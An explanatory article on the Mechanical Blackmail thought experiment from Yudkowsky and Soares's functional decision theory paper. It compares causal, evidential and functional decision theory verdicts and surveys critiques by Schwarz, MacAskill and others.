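# The Mechanical Blackmail Problem in Functional Decision Theory

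## The case, and why causal and evidential decision theory pay

Mechanical Blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a case where followers of the two established theories of rational choice lose money and followers of the paper's own theory do not. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California.

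In the story, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent to the blackmailer within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but does not want to expose herself. She is a perfect predictor of the agent, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the blackmail. The program automatically sends a blackmail letter when it starts. The agent has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

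A causal or evidential decision theorist pays the blackmailer. A functional decision theorist refuses, reasoning that people who would refuse don't get blackmail letters, but the obvious problem with this reasoning is that she has just received one.

### The three theories

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability, so an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for utility, so the $1,000,000 includes everything the agent dislikes about exposure, and the $1,000 includes everything she dislikes about paying, such as hurt pride.

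Under all three theories, the agent maximises expected utility. The theories differ in the hypothetical, the imagined situation she uses to evaluate an option.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. She imagines changing her act and everything it causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would give her the highest expected utility if she learned that she had performed it. The two theories can lead to different choices when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In the standard example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. On the textbook reading, an EDT agent abstains, because abstaining would be good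 news about her health. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus on which theory is right.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's choice as the output of a function that maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. According to FDT, she should choose the output that would give the best outcome, taking into account every place where that function is computed or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two physical systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, such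 as an agent and an accurate model of her, whether the model is a simulation or a set of notes in a predictor's head. If the model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still present.

A coincidental match does not count as dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

### What the stipulations do

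Hardly any detail of the story is idle, and the verdicts can shift when one of them goes.

The blackmailer has to be selective because publication would harm her too. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim doesn't, so the program is worth running only if she is more than about 99.9% sure of payment. If publication did her no harm, she could run the program on everyone and collect from those who pay, and an agent's readiness to refuse would give no protection.

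The program has to be unstoppable because the threat would otherwise not be credible. If the blackmailer could cancel it after the agent refused, she would, since publication would bring her nothing and cost her $1,000,000. An agent who foresaw this would keep the $1,000 whichever theory she followed. Ordinary blackmailers have the same difficulty. In *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a stranger blackmails a countess over an affair and needs a credible commitment to expose her if she does not pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, the program provides that commitment. Payment must also end the threat. If the blackmailer could take the money and publish anyway, or return next month with a new demand, the agent would get much less for her $1,000.

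The blackmailer's prediction makes the letter depend on the agent's own decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) shows why this matters with a related puzzle, in which a predictor rewards people she expects to leave $1,000 on the table. If she predicts only from eye colour, her forecasts may be right 99% of the time and still not depend on anyone's decision function, so an FDT agent takes the $1,000. By the same reasoning, a blackmailer who chose her victims by eye colour would get money from FDT agents as well as from everybody else.

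The case also assumes that the predictor is *perfect*. This assumption makes the case look paradoxical, because nobody who receives the letter ever refuses to pay. Commenters under the LessWrong post *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* objected that it therefore makes no sense to ask what the agent *should* do, since she either is a payer or is not, and she finds out which by watching herself. But this objection would apply equally to any deterministic agent, who takes only one act in any problem, and nobody gives up on advising her for that reason. The objection is still a good reason to check every verdict against a blackmailer who occasionally predicts wrongly.

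The last detail is the "if and only if", which sets two conditions: payers always get the letter, and refusers never do. The case for refusing hardly depends on the first. If the blackmailer wrote to only half of the payers, being a payer would cost $500 on average instead of $1,000, and being a refuser would still cost nothing. Without the second condition, the case for refusing could fail, because refusers would sometimes lose $1,000,000. If the blackmailer sent the letter regardless of her prediction, refusing would have no advantage, and an FDT agent would pay.

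### Lose $1,000 or lose $1,000,000

CDT and EDT agents both judge each act by its result given that the letter has arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their CDT agent Carl. The prediction, the start of the program and the arrival of the letter all lie in Carl's past, so he holds them fixed and asks what his payment would do to a program that is already running. Write V for the value of the outcome and do(...) for an intervention that sets the act and changes only what the act causes. Then:

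- E(V | do(pay), letter) = −$1,000
- E(V | do(refuse), letter) = −$1,000,000

Carl pays because he expects refusing to leave him $999,000 worse off. By the same reasoning, he would pay even if the demand were $999,999, and a blackmailer who can predict him would know this.

Carl's second line is odd because it describes a world in which a perfect predictor expected payment and did not get it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the general flaw of causal hypotheticals, in which the agent imagines that predictors he knows to be perfect make a mistake exactly when he chooses. A causal decision theorist can reply that Carl asked how the money affects the program, and that he answered correctly.

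In the paper's informal account, Eve, the EDT agent, reasons as Carl does and chooses the smaller loss, $1,000 rather than $1,000,000. Her formula does not quite support this conclusion. To evaluate refusing, she has to work out what she would expect given that the letter has come *and* she refuses. With a perfect predictor, that combination has probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability would have her divide by zero, and the value of refusing is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares use the convention that an EDT agent does not consider acts of probability zero. Under this convention Eve still pays, but only because she has no other option left to consider, and the million-dollar loss plays no part in her decision.

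Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to this treatment of EDT. Wolfgang Schwarz is a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal. He points out that many writers, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have denied that conditioning on an event of probability zero must be undefined, and he sees no reason why an act with a defined value should automatically beat one without. He has a point, but Mechanical Blackmail does not hang on it, because a small error rate mends the calculation. (The error rate is the probability that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment and so blackmails someone who will refuse.)

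Suppose it is one in a thousand, and suppose that Eve began by thinking herself as likely to refuse as to pay. Half of the probability belongs to payers, who always get the letter, and half to refusers, who get it one time in a thousand. Given the letter, the probability that she refuses is 0.0005 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or 1 in 1,001. That is tiny, but Eve can condition on it:

- E(V | pay, letter) = −$1,000
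- E(V | refuse, letter) = −$1,000,000

Any error rate above zero gives the same two figures, provided that Eve is not already certain that she will pay. Eve therefore agrees with Carl. If they had been warned in advance, both would have paid for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

### The virus and the trading agent

The case descends from the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Later writers usually date this MIRI technical report to its 2015 version. The victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher gets hold of the agent's source code and can therefore predict its actions perfectly. The researcher builds a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can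 keep it dormant only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only once quite sure that the agent will pay.

Soares and Fallenstein presented this problem as an objection to CDT alone. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. They proposed that the agent instead choose a policy, a rule for what to do given each possible observation, and follow it whatever it observes.

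The 2017 version keeps the structure of the older case but replaces the trading program with an unspecified "agent" and the market crash with a damaging secret. The blackmailer's caution becomes an explicit "if and only if" condition, and the criticism now covers EDT as well as CDT. The demand also falls from two thirds of the threatened loss, which made giving in nearly as bad as holding out, to a thousandth. Refusing once the letter has come therefore looks far more reckless, which makes the newer case a harder test for anyone who wants to defend refusal.

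### XOR Blackmail, where Carl changes sides

The same 2017 paper contains a second blackmail problem, XOR Blackmail, which readers easily confuse with the first. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that the predictor sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The letter arrives, and what it states is true.

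Eve pays because, given the letter, paying means there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. She faced the same figures in Mechanical Blackmail and treats them the same way here.

Carl refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail because paying cannot change whether his house has termites. If t is his probability that it does, he expects to lose $1,001,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) by paying and $1,000,000 × t by refusing, so paying is $1,000 worse for every value of t. As a CDT agent, he pays only when paying causes a better outcome. The same principle leads him to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, where his money stops a program.

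The FDT agent, Fiona, refuses to pay in both cases. In XOR Blackmail her calculation matches Carl's, because the infestation depends on neither her payment nor her decision function. Her decision function does affect whether the letter comes, but according to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, paying only changes the conditions under which the predictor sends it, which does not really improve her situation.

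XOR Blackmail also descends from the MIRI report, where Soares and Fallenstein call it Evidential Blackmail. In that version, the bad news is a scandal with a probability of 0.4%, and the letter-writer wants $100 million. An agent disposed to pay would get the letter whenever there was no scandal, or 99.6% of the time, and would spend an average of $99.6 million for nothing. Yudkowsky, in his LessWrong entry *Termite dilemma*, objects to the name because people don't normally understand "blackmail" this way. The objection seems fair, since the letter-writer did not put the termites there and does not threaten anyone with them.

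### Publication

Of the two problems, only XOR Blackmail appeared in a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky and Soares posted their paper online in October 2017 and also submitted it to a journal. Schwarz recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. He complained, among other things, that the paper did not explain how to work out probabilities on the supposition that a mathematical function had a different output, and that it did not discuss a similar theory, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. The paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz attributes the rejection mainly to a lack of clarity and accuracy, and denies that Yudkowsky and Soares's standing outside academia had much to do with it.

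Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in The Journal of Philosophy in May 2020. It was already in circulation by April 2017, when MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* answered a reader's questions about it. The journal article argues for FDT from XOR Blackmail and from several puzzles about a personified Death who predicts where his victims will be. It does not discuss Mechanical Blackmail. The 2026 LessWrong essay *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* says that no academic decision theorist holds FDT. Its author had learned that Levinstein does not hold it either. A commenter replied that a significant share of the leading philosophers who now do some of their work in industry accept some version of FDT.

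## How functional decision theory reaches refusal

Fiona, the FDT agent, receives the same letter as Carl and Eve and has the same beliefs about the program. She refuses to pay because she uses a different hypothetical to work out what refusing would cost her.

### Two nodes and two hypotheticals

Yudkowsky and Soares represent Fiona's beliefs as a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Her decision function has two nodes, one for its output if she gets the letter and one for its output if she doesn't. The blackmailer predicts how Fiona would respond to blackmail, so the forecast depends on the "letter" node. The forecast determines which node controls Fiona's act. If the blackmailer expects payment, she starts the program, Fiona gets the letter, and the "letter" node controls what Fiona does. Otherwise the "no letter" node does.

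Once the letter has arrived, Fiona intervenes on the "letter" node. She sets it first to "pay" and then to "refuse", and each time follows the arrows to see what else changes:

- With the node at "pay", the blackmailer foresees payment and starts the program. The letter comes, and Fiona loses $1,000.
- With the node at "refuse", the blackmailer foresees refusal and leaves the program alone. No letter comes, and Fiona loses nothing.

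Write F(letter) for the output of her function when the letter comes. With a perfect predictor, the two values are:

- E(V | do(F(letter) = pay)) = −$1,000
- E(V | do(F(letter) = refuse)) = $0

Carl's formulas had the word "letter" after the intervention, which limited him to worlds in which the letter had come. Fiona's have no such limit. The letter still affects what she does, because it tells her which node to set, and without it she would have set the other one. But she could have worked out both values a week earlier and got the same figures, so the letter's arrival cannot change her mind. (Many critics object at exactly this point that the letter has, after all, arrived.)

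### The transparent Newcomb problem

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Fiona refuses for the same reason that she leaves money behind in the transparent Newcomb problem. In that problem, an agent faces two transparent boxes, and box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. When Carl and Eve see both boxes full, they take both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

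Fiona intervenes on the node for what she does when she sees that B is full. If she sets it to "take only B", then B is full 99% of the time and she gets $990,010 on average, including the $1,000 she takes when B is empty. If she sets it to "take both", B is usually empty and she averages $11,000. She therefore takes only B and leaves the $1,000 she can see in the other box. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case also lists the full box as an observation, apparently by mistake. They leave it out of their arithmetic, and conditioning on it would make taking both boxes $1,000 better than taking only B.

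To make Fiona's choice seem less strange, they compare it with Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver rescues a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is in town. Many people think he should pay, although by then paying gains him nothing.

The reasoning is the same in Mechanical Blackmail, but the results look different. An agent who takes only box B nearly always sees a full box and gets a million dollars. An agent who refuses blackmail rarely gets a letter, but when she does, she loses a million dollars. Someone could therefore accept Fiona's choice about the boxes and still object to her choice about the letter.

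### The break-even error rate

The calculation extends easily to a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Let c be the demand, D the damage from publication, e the error rate and q the probability that a payer gets blackmailed. Fiona expects to lose q × c if her function outputs "pay" and e × D if it outputs "refuse". She refuses when

e × D < q × c

which means that the error rate has to be below q × c / D. With the paper's figures and q = 1, the break-even point is 0.1%.

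Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of the break-even error rate. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. In the other example, the error rate is "0.011%" and Fiona pays, which does not follow, because refusing would cost only $110 on average. The figure appears in the May 2018 revision. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 and Fiona does pay.

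FDT's verdict is quite sensitive to the size of the demand and to how often payers and refusers are blackmailed. If the blackmailer writes to only half of the payers, the break-even point falls to 0.05%, and Fiona now pays at an error rate of 0.09%, where she refused before. In the older story of the virus and the trading agent, the demand was two thirds of the damage, so the agent would refuse even if the researcher wrongly released the virus on 60% of refusers. Schwarz takes FDT to recommend refusing in a version where the blackmailer asks for only $1 and is "extremely reliable". If exposure costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing in that version only when fewer than one refuser in a million gets a letter.

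The same inequality determines whether blackmail is profitable. Exposure also costs the blackmailer D, so if half of her possible victims would refuse to pay, she makes money exactly when e × D is less than q × c. A blackmailer who errs often enough for Fiona to pay her would therefore lose money, unless payers outnumber refusers.

### Choosing a policy

In the paper's main formula, Fiona chooses an act at one node. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they would prefer her to choose a whole policy, meaning an act for both nodes at once, but that as far as they can tell this matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. It makes no difference here. Two of the four policies waste $1,000 by paying the blackmailer when no letter comes. The other two are "pay if the letter comes" and "refuse if the letter comes", and Fiona has already worked out their values.

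But Carl and Eve can also refuse if they choose a policy before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Carl's policy then helps cause the prediction, so he expects to lose q × c if his policy is to pay and e × D if it is to refuse. Eve expects the same losses, because learning that her policy is to refuse gives her good evidence that no letter will come. At an error rate of 0.09%, both choose to refuse.

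In before-the-letter evaluation, the agent judges a policy by its expected result before she knows whether anyone will blackmail her. A theory is updateless if it has her choose her policy this way and keep to it whatever she then observes.

An updateless agent still acts on what she learns. The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that an agent who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to keep choosing them even after tasting showed that she prefers hummus. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replies in the post's comments that the best policy by her original beliefs is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This gives the same advice as updating on the taste, because her policy has no effect on what she tastes. In Mechanical Blackmail, the policy affects whether the letter comes, and the two methods give different advice.

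*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to separate how much of Fiona's refusal comes from being updateless and how much comes from subjunctive dependence. The paper adds a node for the agent's decision rule to an ordinary causal graph, then defines an updateless and an "updateful" version of each of three decision theories. An updateful agent conditions on what she has observed. In the transparent Newcomb problem, all three updateless agents take one box and all three updateful agents take both.

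Their formulas also separate updateless from updateful agents in Mechanical Blackmail. Updateless CDT, EDT and FDT agents all refuse when the error rate is low enough. An updateful FDT agent pays, although she still accepts that the forecast depends on her decision function. Refusal in this case therefore depends mainly on being updateless. Subjunctive dependence matters more in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Even an updateless CDT agent defects there, because changing her own rule would not physically cause the copy's rule to change.

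Carl's policy can affect the prediction only if he adopts it before the prediction is made. If he first thinks about blackmail when the letter arrives, it is too late for that, and ordinary CDT gives him no reason to adopt a new policy. Fiona doesn't need to have a policy in advance, because she treats the prediction as depending on her decision function no matter when she computes it.

MacDermott and colleagues also explain why the story contains no contradiction. Suppose the blackmailer predicted whether Fiona would send money, and Fiona's policy was to send it only if no letter came. If the blackmailer predicted payment, the letter would come and she would not pay; if the blackmailer predicted no payment, no letter would come and she would pay, so either prediction would be wrong. This contradiction disappears if the prediction depends on the agent's policy instead of her act. The paper's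 wording already ensures this, because the blackmailer predicts what the agent would do *upon receiving the blackmail*, which every policy specifies.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

Schwarz doubts that Fiona's hypotheticals make sense. The output of her function for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if that output is "refuse", supposing that it is "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They avoid the problem by giving Fiona a finished graph. Her answer depends on an arrow already drawn from the "letter" node to the forecast, and they leave open how she could discover such arrows herself.

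Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing an impossible proposition, and he has three worries. First, mathematicians usually suppose a falsehood to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. On that model, Fiona could conclude both that paying would bring the letter and that paying would prevent the letter. Second, her probabilities would become incoherent, since she would be certain of basic arithmetic and also of something that arithmetic rules out. Third, if Fiona supposes that FDT pays this blackmailer, it is unclear whether she must also suppose that it pays kidnappers. If so, she might refuse here because of what refusing would gain her in a different problem.

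Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though it may well be true. The comparison is fair while Fiona is still deciding. It helps less once she has worked out that she refuses and still needs to know what would have happened if she had paid. Demski thinks that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, goes a long way towards answering the worry about coherence, but he concedes that it has so far produced only something closer to EDT.

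Schwarz suggests an easier supposition, that Fiona is the kind of agent who pays in this problem. This claim is contingent, because some possible agents do pay, and a blackmailer who can tell payers from refusers will treat them differently. The expected losses are again q × c and e × D. The case for refusing Mechanical Blackmail therefore does not need the impossible supposition, though Schwarz still thinks refusing is the wrong choice.

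He also objects that FDT evaluates refusing by looking at situations in which nobody refuses anything. If the blackmailer is perfect, Fiona gets no letter in her "refuse" hypothetical, so she never refuses. If the error rate is 0.09%, she refuses 0.09% of the time. But trivially, if she were to refuse, she would refuse, so Fiona cannot be working out what would happen if she refused.

Schwarz is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if she were. Her calculation still works, because she sets the output of a function rather than an act. But his point undermines their claim that FDT differs from CDT only in its hypotheticals and can therefore borrow a theorem by James Joyce. That theorem derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference. Schwarz points out that it requires an act to be true on the supposition used to evaluate it.

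### Which blackmailers are modelling the agent

MacAskill's objections concern the arrow from Fiona's function to the forecast. He notes that a predictor need not run anyone's algorithm and may know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. A blackmailer could likewise send threats to people from countries where most victims pay. On the most natural reading of FDT, Fiona would pay this blackmailer, or one who went by eye colour, but would refuse an equally accurate blackmailer who simulated her.

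Fiona may not know which kind of blackmailer she is facing. Suppose she thinks the blackmailer is either a perfect simulator or someone who chooses targets by nationality and would write to her with probability one half whatever her policy. Letters from the second kind count towards the error rate, so Fiona should refuse only if she is more than 99.8% sure that the blackmailer is a simulator. Someone who gets a real letter would find it hard to be that sure about a stranger.

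In Sjölander's causal model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory can influence the prediction, for instance through her eye movements or body language. A blackmailer who reads such signs in Fiona is responding to effects of how she decides, even without simulating her. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so Fiona can count on this blackmailer to notice that she would refuse. MacAskill's objection applies to cues that her way of deciding does not affect, such as her nationality.

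*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that a forecast based on a category such as nationality still depends on the agent's decision function, because it rests on the behaviour of earlier participants, who had decision functions too. If earlier victims reasoned as Fiona does, then supposing that her function refuses means supposing that they refused too, in which case the blackmailer's records would be different. Demski makes a similar suggestion about the Scots, but adds that the link might be too weak to change the prediction. He is also content for FDT agents to take both boxes against some crude predictors. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its motivation, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

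MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign on exactly the results that ours leaves unsigned. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation, but if it means "negative", they run different algorithms. Likewise, whether the blackmailer's computer runs Fiona's decision function would depend on how someone chose to interpret its states, and so would Fiona's decision.

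*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* repeats the argument. One reader replies that David Chalmers has an account of when two systems implement the same computation, and that on this account the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Demski thinks that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs such an account anyway. But he agrees with MacAskill that a good account must not imply that the same algorithm is running all over the place, for example in the US economy, and he regards this as one of the main obstacles.

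### Whether causal decision theory is any better off

Defenders of FDT often reply that CDT has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a deterministic world Carl can perform only one act, but he still imagines performing others. If Fiona can't sensibly be said to "control" her function, then neither can Carl be said to control his act. Demski adds that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given.

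Schwarz rejects the comparison. When Carl considers refusing, he can suppose that his decision function outputs "refuse" and that the blackmailer has made a mistake. This could happen if the blackmailer is merely reliable, and if the blackmailer is perfect, it contradicts the story but not arithmetic. There is also a practical difference, because one could, at least in principle, learn the effects of an act by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results, as MacDermott and colleagues describe. They know of no such method for FDT, even in principle, and say that the theory has "an epistemic problem". So the two theories are not on a par, although Demski may be right that a full account of causal hypotheticals would eventually have to address mathematical ones too.

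Demski's stronger reply appeals to updateless decision theory (UDT), an earlier proposal by Wei Dai. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities she started with. Demski argues that this rule is perfectly clear and needs no impossible suppositions when a problem involves one agent and her choices and the chance events form a tree. Mechanical Blackmail fits such a tree if the blackmailer's simulation counts as an earlier point at which the agent has the same information, so that a single policy covers both points. A policy of paying then loses $1,000, while a policy of refusing loses nothing.

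But anyone who draws this tree already assumes that the simulation and the agent must act alike, which MacAskill disputes. Soares and Fallenstein were also less confident about UDT in general. They wrote that a satisfactory formal version would need a deeper understanding of what follows from a false claim about the agent's own program, and they were not sure that any satisfactory method exists.

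Fiona could avoid the impossible suppositions by asking what she would expect if she learned that her function refuses. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. If the blackmailer chose her victims by a gene correlated with paying, Fiona would now refuse because refusing is evidence that she lacks the gene. By the same reasoning, she would give up harmless smoking in the lesion case, a result FDT was supposed to avoid. MacDermott and colleagues are less troubled by this because philosophers dispute whether the lesion case is well defined. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Agents who follow it refuse in both XOR Blackmail and Mechanical Blackmail.

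*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) also grants that FDT may be poorly defined, and proposes a "pragmatic" version to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz raise.

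## The objection that the letter has already arrived

Fiona's calculation would come out the same if she had not received the letter, and many philosophers think this is where FDT goes wrong. Schwarz made the objection briefly in 2018. In his example, someone can keep a ruinous indiscretion secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and he says she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for her, since she already has a blackmailer.

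### One dollar against ruin

Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might be blackmailed. He also assumes that the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. This removes the usual practical reason for refusing blackmailers, which is that giving in encourages them and others to try again.

FDT recommends refusing, which is the advice the objector disputes, only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin would cost Fiona $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1, she breaks even when he wrongly threatens one refuser in a million. If he wrongly threatens one in a thousand, refusing costs her $1,000 on average, so she pays. She refuses if he wrongly threatens only one in ten million, because refusing then costs ten cents on average.

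In that last case, refusing is better by 90 cents when evaluated before the letter arrives, but paying is better by $999,999 when evaluated afterwards. Schwarz thinks only the second figure matters to someone who has received the threat, but he admits this is "not much of an objection". He finds refusing insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and he thinks neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

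### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

MacAskill tried to supply such a premise in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Mechanical Blackmail knows that the program is running and what each act will cost her, so under this principle she should pay.

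Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent gives probability one to whatever she counts as evidence, and that he could state a similar principle for near-certainty.

He illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The predictor also left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and that the bomb was therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another predictor.

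CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if her function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did the same, so the box is almost certainly safe. MacAskill considers this advice much less plausible than even the worst that CDT or EDT gives.

Bomb has the same structure as Mechanical Blackmail. The prediction depends on the agent's decision function, a small payment prevents a great loss, and the agent faces that loss only because the predictor expected her to pay. But MacAskill replaces the million dollars with an agonising death and makes the error rate almost zero. He also removes the extortion. Nobody profits from the $100, so the agent can't see taking Left as standing up to a criminal, whereas refusing blackmail may appeal to people partly because they see it that way.

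In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a LessWrong post defending FDT, Heighn calculates that Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. A commenter under MacAskill's post suspects that such numbers distort people's judgement. Most people would not press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although driving across town to save $100 is much riskier. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left then seems far less horrifying, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent knows it will leave her $900 worse off than taking Right. MacAskill's objection therefore doesn't depend on the horror.

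MacAskill also does not say whether the simulated agent in Bomb saw a bomb. Another commenter points out that if it saw none, it would naturally have taken Left, and a real bomb could only be there by mistake. Even an updateless agent would then take Right, since what she does on seeing a bomb has no effect on the prediction. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent saw a bomb. Mechanical Blackmail avoids this ambiguity because the blackmailer explicitly predicts what the agent would do on receiving the letter.

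### Cutting off a leg for no benefit

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. Besides Bomb, he describes a case in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent and wakes her only if he expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and waking is very good for her. Under FDT, she should cut off the leg. But by then she has been awake for thirty years, and cutting it off can't make it more likely that she woke.

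The leg case is in one way harder for FDT than blackmail, because FDT's defenders can't say that the awkward situation hardly ever arises. An FDT agent who refuses blackmail rarely suffers for refusing, but in the leg case she wakes 99.9% of the time and loses a leg each time.

Some defenders of FDT object that the phrase "for no benefit" is loaded, since the agent benefits from having a decision function that outputs this act. Bentham's Bulldog replies that when she picks up the knife, she knows exactly what will follow, and none of it is good for her. He grants that it is useful to be someone who refuses blackmail. If a reliable predictor demands $100 and threatens only people who would pay, refusers do better over time. But he thinks decision theory is about what it is rational to do at the moment of choice, and someone already facing the threat should pay the $100 to keep her life from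 being ruined.

He had argued along the same lines as omnizoid, the name he used in his debate with Heighn. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, he says that FDT may be a fine account of what kind of agent to be but is a terrible account of what is wise in a particular situation. Heighn denies any difference in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*. He argues that an agent does X only if her decision procedure outputs X, so if doing X is wise, she should want to be an agent who does X, and vice versa.

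Heighn is right that nobody can do X without being the kind of agent who does X. But the predictor responds to the agent's procedure before she uses it. Heighn's equivalence assumes that this response counts in favour of the act, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Whether a refuser ever holds the letter

The quickest reply to Schwarz is that his situation can't happen. A perfect blackmailer never writes to a refuser, so a follower of FDT never ends up refusing and losing $1,000,000. A reader made this point under Schwarz's post in 2019, saying that nearly all the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible.

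Soares develops the idea in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. In a deterministic world, an agent performs only one of the acts she considers, and the others are inconsistent with a full enough description of that world. Soares thinks the whole point of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes inconsistent, or at least very unlikely. He is discussing XOR Blackmail, but the argument also applies to Mechanical Blackmail. To predict what Fiona would do, the blackmailer has to imagine her holding the letter, before knowing whether that scene is consistent. If Fiona would refuse, the scene is inconsistent, and the blackmailer leaves her alone. "Forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked," Soares writes. He suggests imagining that the agent, even while she holds the letter, is not yet sure whether her world is a contradictory one.

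His anonymous correspondent accepts that FDT is the best algorithm to have in advance. But the correspondent thinks an agent who cares about her own life from now on, and not about other instances of herself, should do whatever is best given what she now knows.

With a perfect predictor, Soares has a strong case, because the loss that worries Schwarz never occurs. Schwarz answered his 2019 reader by saying that all his examples involve fallible predictors, so nothing in them is impossible. At an error rate of 0.09%, at which Fiona refuses to pay $1,000, 900 out of every million refusers get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, so their situation is not contradictory. The reader had anticipated this answer and said that such cases are less likely than those in which FDT does better, which is true but no longer shows that the cases are impossible.

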